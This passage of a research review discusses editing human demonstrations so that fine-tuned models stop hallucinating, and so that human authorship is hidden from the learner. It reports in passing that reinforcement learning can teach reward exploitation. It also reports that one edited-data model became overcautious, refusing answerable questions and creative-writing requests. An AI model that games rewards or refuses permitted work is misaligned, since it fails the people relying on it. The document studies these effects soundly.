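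Let z be something the person knows and the learner does not, such as the title of the book about the two treaties. The learner's best prediction of the person's next action a, after the history h, is

$$P(a\mid h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h)\,P(a\mid h,z)$$

Sampling an action from this formula is equivalent to picking a plausible value of z at random and then acting like someone who knows it is true. This is why a learner that has never seen the title can invent one.

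A learner that knows more than the demonstrator makes the opposite mistake. It gathers information it doesn't need, then ignores what it knows, making its decision as poor as the person's. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it wastes effort and could lead developers to underestimate the model. Both mistakes can occur in one model, because the person may know more than the model in one area and less in another. The same problem arises with skills. If using a calculator has a small drawback, a learner that is better at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will still use the calculator as often as the demonstrator did.

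Developers could try to give the learner everything the person knew, but Gao points out that if they forget something, the learner will guess and nothing will warn them of the mistake. Reinforcement learning discourages wrong levels of confidence because they earn less reward, but it can also teach a model to exploit flaws in the reward. Editing the demonstration avoids the problem by ensuring that it reflects no knowledge the learner lacks.

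### Training on facts the model does not know

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested what happens without such editing. They sorted questions by whether a model could already answer them, and found that fine-tuning on facts new to the model made it give wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and looked for the cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*.

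They asked the model each question several times, with different sample questions and answers in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model was right every time, and as unknown if it was never right. The training data contained 8,000 facts of each kind, and a separate set of known facts served as the test. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned the question format and reached 93% on the test. As it learned the unknown facts, its score fell by about 15 percentage points. The same model trained only on known facts finished at 95.8%.

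The forgetting came mainly from interference between similar names. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by inventing facts about places with realistic names, such as Bergadena, and about places with random codes for names. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan, but even a million facts about the coded places caused almost no forgetting. Another possible explanation, close to Gao's, is that a model that must answer every training question may learn to answer whether or not it knows. If that were the main cause, both kinds of facts should have done about the same damage.

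This result does not refute Gao, because it concerns facts the model had learned before this training, whereas Gao's argument is about things it had never learned. A demonstration full of unfamiliar facts could do both kinds of damage.

Kaplan and colleagues also found two ways to prevent most of the forgetting without editing the training text. Updating only the model's attention layers, which carry information between words, kept the test score at 93.1%, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. Penalising the model for drifting from its own earlier predictions let it learn nearly all of them and limited the drop in test score to about 2 points. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) also leave the text unchanged, but lower the model's confidence in words that state poorly supported facts. These methods may protect a model's knowledge, but they don't hide anything about the author,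 because the person's facts remain in the training text.

### Removing what the model does not know

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, edited the text itself. They use the term knowledge-aligned fine-tuning for training on demonstrations from which an editor has removed facts the model does not already know. Their demonstrations were the first replies in 3,468 English conversations from OASST1, the collection in which human volunteers played the assistant. The model to be trained was Qwen 3 4B, before it had learned to follow instructions. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, did the editing in four steps:

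1. It split each human reply into separate claims and set aside those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions. Unstated knowledge counted as a claim too. Anyone who writes a haiku, for example, has to know that it has three lines.
2. For each remaining claim, it wrote five differently worded questions. Qwen answered each one twice, without seeing the reply.
3. It judged whether each of the ten answers supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither.
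4. It rewrote the reply without the claims that Qwen did not know, while keeping the style and structure. If too little was left to answer the user, it wrote a refusal.

A claim counted as known if at least two of Qwen's answers to the five questions supported it and no more than two contradicted it. For example, the claim that the Treaty of Zaragoza dates from 1529 would be kept if Qwen gave 1529 in three answers and 1528 in another. It would be removed if Qwen gave a wrong year in three answers, even if the other two were right.

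This rule tests whether a claim agrees with the model, not whether it is true. It would probably remove many human slips along with the human's extra knowledge, but a misconception shared by the person and the model would pass. Of the claims that needed factual knowledge, 79.4% counted as known. About seven in eight of all claims survived, including those that needed no factual knowledge.

Becker and colleagues then compared training on the edited replies with training on the originals. In one test, WildHalu, the trained models answered questions on 500 people, places and other things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. In the other, they wrote biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. An automatic checker split the answers into claims and looked for evidence for each.

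| | WildHalu, original replies | WildHalu, edited replies | Biographies, original replies | Biographies, edited replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims with support | 76.6% | 84.2% | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Number of supported claims | 8,059 | 6,157 | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Refusals | 2 | 55 | 4 | 252 |

These figures imply that unsupported claims on biographies fell by about 7,000, from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while supported claims fell by roughly 2,500. On WildHalu, unsupported claims fell by about 1,300 and supported claims by about 1,900, a less favourable tradeoff. The paper also reports a score that counts every refusal as fully supported. On biographies, this score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, which overstates the improvement for someone who wanted a biography.

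The edited data taught the model to answer only when it knew the answer, rather than always. A further experiment shows that adding refusals to the training data taught this only when the other replies stayed within what the model knew. Becker and colleagues made three training sets, each with the same 302 refusals and 1,777 other replies. Qwen knew all, half or none of the claims in the other replies that needed factual knowledge. The resulting models refused to write 214, 13 and 4 of the biographies, respectively.

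In this experiment, an even mixture of known and unknown facts did little better than unknown facts alone. The share of supported claims in biographies was 51.8% with only known facts, 39.5% with the even mixture and 39.1% with only unknown facts. The experiment used only one model and did not control for the number of claims, which was higher on average in the replies with known facts.

The model trained on edited replies was sometimes too cautious. On questions about made-up concepts, it refused 66.3% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training, but more of its refusals were to questions it could have answered. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing. Its average score on four tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9.

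Removing knowledge from the human demonstrations cannot hide their author by itself, because it can only lower the person's score. In the invented 20-item test, the model does better than the person on the last ten items, and removing correct human answers there would widen that gap. The edit also puts refusals where the untrained model would have made something up, though training reduces this difference because the model learns to refuse as well.

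### Mistakes and their corrections

An editor who wants human episodes to look like a capable model's would also correct the slips. People have already removed them from much of their writing. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that people who notice an error in an article delete it, so training data rarely contains an error followed directly by its correction. The researchers tested whether models would benefit from training on more of these corrected errors.

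One experiment used computer-generated word problems in which the solver works out one quantity after another. The typical error is to start on a quantity before finding the numbers it depends on. The researchers inserted such errors into correct solutions, following each with a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step. They trained models from scratch on either these solutions or error-free ones, using the same amount of text. On problems much longer than any in training, accuracy was 78% for models trained on error-free solutions and about 95% for models trained on solutions with a 50% chance of an error at each step.

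The models made few mistakes even when the training data had a 20% chance of an error at each step. They went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. A correct step was still the most likely one at every point, so a model that usually takes the most likely step rarely repeats the errors. The models still learned to recover from their own errors.

Noticing an error is easier than correcting it. The internal activity of a model trained only on error-free solutions often contained signs that it had made a mistake, but letting the model try again whenever a detector found these signs raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. Ye and colleagues also could not add the skill of correcting errors later with light fine-tuning, which changes few of a model's parameters. Full retraining worked, but it needed as much text as the original training. If this also holds for ordinary language models,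 developers who remove mistakes from their main training data cannot restore the skill later without extensive retraining.

The slips don't have to be realistic to teach recovery. Placing a later step of the solution too early and then taking it back worked almost as well as a properly constructed error. But if the goal is concealment, crude slips in a model's episodes would still look different from human ones.

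*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested failed to correct errors in their own output that they did correct when the errors came from someone else. It links this difference to the shortage of corrections in training data. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error often prompted the correction, so the models could correct these errors but did not do so unprompted. The difference in how models treat their own errors and other people's resembles the split in behaviour that motivates hiding authorship.

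More recent work deliberately builds training data from errors. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes solutions in which a wrong step is followed by a backtracking marker and a verified continuation. Training on corrected errors may not help, however. In a small pilot, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) replaced some of a model's usual training with verified corrections of errors. The model became better at predicting the corrections, but it solved fewer problems from a flawed start than a model given only the usual training. The original model already solved 86% to 92% of the problems, which left little room for improvement.

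### Recovery in robot demonstrations

Robot researchers have more direct experience with human slips. In *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* (2016), people showed a simulated robot arm how to move objects. They dropped things, missed their grip and bumped into shelves, and usually tried again. The researchers kept every attempt, including the failures, and the robot learned to correct its own mistakes. They doubt it would often have finished a task otherwise, but they don't report training a robot on cleaned-up demonstrations for comparison.

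*DART* (2017) adds random disturbances to a robot's movements while a person controls it, so the person has to recover from them. On a real robot, this worked significantly better than ordinary behavioural cloning. According to *Disturbance-Injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (2022), DART adjusts the disturbances to reduce an upper limit on the mismatch between the demonstrations and the situations the robot gets into.

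The argument for hiding authorship rests on the same mismatch, so DART partly conceals authorship without any later editing. It also improves on slips that an editor invents, because a person responds to each error the machine introduces, and the demonstration still shows how a person recovers. However, developers have to introduce the errors while recording, and random disturbances are better suited to moving a robot arm than to writing an essay.

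### Slips that nobody corrects

These benefits depend on the author repairing the mistake. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyse demonstrators whose slips stay in the record. At each step, the demonstrator takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and an action from some other distribution with probability η. The learner should match what the demonstrator would have achieved without slips. In the worst case, the number of fixed demonstrations it needs grows in proportion to

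$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$$

where H is the number of steps in the task. If the demonstrator slips at 1% of steps, this factor is about 2.8 for a task of 100 steps and about 24,000 for a task of 1,000 steps. The reason is that (1 − η) to the power H is the share of demonstrations with no slip at all. In long tasks that share is tiny, and the data contain little evidence of how a clean attempt would continue.

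The learner can avoid this growth by making its own attempts and asking the demonstrator what to do at each step. The demonstrator may still slip when answering, but the slip does not change what happens next. The number of attempts needed then grows much more slowly with the length of the task. It need not grow at all if, apart from slips, the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the slips are neither too frequent nor too concentrated on a few wrong actions.

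Sriraman and colleagues tested this on sums of 31 numbers. The demonstrating model had a 20% chance of making an error at each step, and everything it wrote after an error was random. The learner learned nothing from ordinary imitation. It also learned nothing from existing methods that query the demonstrator about the learner's attempts, even after more than a million interactions. With two new versions of these methods, in which the learner always took its most likely action during its attempts, it reached perfect accuracy. When the demonstrator made no errors, the learner learned fastest from ordinary imitation.

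Correcting unrepaired slips can therefore improve a demonstration and remove a clue to its authorship. This does not conflict with the results of Ye and colleagues, because every error in their data came with a marker and a correction. An editor would do best to correct the slips the author missed and leave the ones the author repaired, but the repaired slips would remain clues to authorship.

Asking a person for advice during the learner's own attempts also removes much of the reason for hiding authorship. The earlier steps are then always the learner's, in both training and use, so it never continues from human-looking steps, after which it might behave differently. But a person has to advise throughout each attempt, and few developers could afford that for millions of long episodes.

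### Retelling a solution in the model's own words

An editor can also let the learner write the demonstrations, using the human work as a guide. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mind the Gap* with about 48,000 mathematics problems and their worked solutions. The model tried each problem ten times. If any attempt reached the right answer, one such attempt replaced the expert's solution. If none did, the model was shown the expert's solution and asked to solve the problem "in your own way", again with ten attempts. If those all failed too, the expert's solution stayed in the data.

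| Source of the final solution | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| The model, unaided | 28,752 (60%) | 26,947 (56%) |
| The model, after reading the expert's solution | 11,620 (24%) | 16,335 (34%) |
| The expert | 7,634 (16%) | 4,719 (10%) |

Training on this mixture raised Qwen's average on five mathematics tests from 21.7% to 30.3%, while training on the experts' solutions raised it only to 23.2%. Training Llama on the experts' solutions lowered its average from 15.4% to 11.4%, while training it on the mixture raised the average to 19.1%. A different training method improved the results with both kinds of data, but the mixture still gave better results.

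Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, argue that such retellings fit the model less well than they seem to, because the model writes them with a solution in view but will see only the question after training. They therefore trained a separate rewriter by reinforcement learning. A rewrite gets no reward unless its final answer is right and another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges its reasoning sound. Rewrites that pass get extra reward for differing from other rewrites of the same solution and for having a low average surprise per token, measured by the original model without the solution in view. Rewarding low surprise trains the rewriter to reduce one of the cues that a learner might use to recognise an author, although its designers had a different purpose.

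That purpose was to stop training on mathematics from damaging other abilities. For Llama-3.2-3B, training on the experts' solutions raised the mathematics average from 18.9 to 21.8 but lowered the average on other subjects from 45.2 to 37.3. Training on the rewrites gave 21.1 in mathematics and 43.2 in the other subjects. The method from *Mind the Gap* scored lower on both, with 20.3 and 40.4. Without the reward for low surprise, the average on other subjects was only 39.4, so fitting the text to the model affected the model's other abilities, not just the text's appearance.

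The model's rewrites need to be checked for correctness. Becker and colleagues also tried an older method, FLAME, which replaces human replies to factual questions with the untrained model's own replies and does not check them. The resulting model had support for 73.0% of the claims in its WildHalu answers, compared with 76.6% after training on the human replies. When they kept only self-written claims that Wikipedia supported, the figure rose to 80.1%. A program can check answers in mathematics but not the waiter's tact, so a model that rewrites the waiter's conversation could remove the behavior the human was meant to demonstrate.

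Even correct rewrites can damage a model. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, worked with a 7-billion-parameter model that normally reasons at length. When it could see a solution, it wrote much shorter reasoning. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from about 183 per response to 9, and they were also rarer relative to the length of the text. The researchers then trained copies of the model on 800 correct responses of one kind or the other:

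| Training data | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | MATH500 (broader set) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Responses written without a solution in view | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Responses written with a solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to the missing expressions of doubt, which give a model a chance to detect its own errors. The responses written with a solution in view were also about a sixth as long, so part of the loss may come from shorter reasoning. Gao's argument applies here even though the model is trained on its own text, because it produced that text with access to the answer and then learns to reproduce the same confidence without that access.

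The gains in *Mind the Gap* do not contradict this. In that study, each model received solutions only for the problems it could not solve, and neither model normally writes thousands of words of hesitant reasoning. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about a related technique, in which a model learns to match the predictions it makes when given the answer. They found that the reported gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems.

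### The human text that remains

None of these studies set out to conceal authorship, and none tested whether a person, a classifier or the trained model could still identify the author after the editing. The closest measurement comes from Zhao and colleagues, who calculated how probable each solution was according to the model. These are the average log-probabilities for Qwen, where a value closer to zero means that the model expected the text more:

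| Problems | Expert's solution | Model's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Solved unaided | −184 | −83 |
| Solved after reading the solution | −281 | −259 |
| Never solved | −296 | none |

Rewriting made a large difference on the problems the model could solve unaided and a small difference on those it needed help with. The text did not change for the problems it never solved. These figures reflect length as well as authorship, since harder problems tend to have longer solutions, and a longer text is less probable as a whole. Wang and colleagues report that training on their rewrites started with a lower loss than training on the experts' solutions or on earlier kinds of rewrite, which is indirect evidence that their rewrites were more probable under the model.

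Keeping the expert's solution where rewriting fails makes the expert's wording a reliable sign that a problem is hard for the model. Before the editing, the wording did not indicate difficulty. Afterwards, it appears only in the 16% of cases where Qwen failed twenty times. A learner that recognises the wording could treat these problems differently from the rest, and they are the ones where it has the most to learn from people.

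People wrote only some of the expert solutions in these datasets. Wang and colleagues explain that one of their two sources consists of exam and forum solutions that its makers translated and reformatted, and that strong language models wrote the solutions in the other. The datasets therefore show how rewriting affects text from an author other than the model being trained, but they may underestimate how much a person's unedited work would stand out.

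The editor could leave out the problems where rewriting fails. Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-3B, for which about a quarter of the rewrites failed the check. Leaving out those problems lowered the mathematics average from 21.1 to 20.3, a loss of more than a third of the improvement over the original model. The average on other subjects rose slightly, from 43.2 to 43.7. Some of the loss in mathematics may come from having a quarter less training data.

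Another possibility is to take the model's own failed attempt, delete everything from the first wrong step onward, and add the words "Unsure from here", as *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes. Applying this to the hardest problems would leave no human wording for a learner to recognise. It would teach the learner where to stop, but it would discard the human's solution to the rest of the problem.
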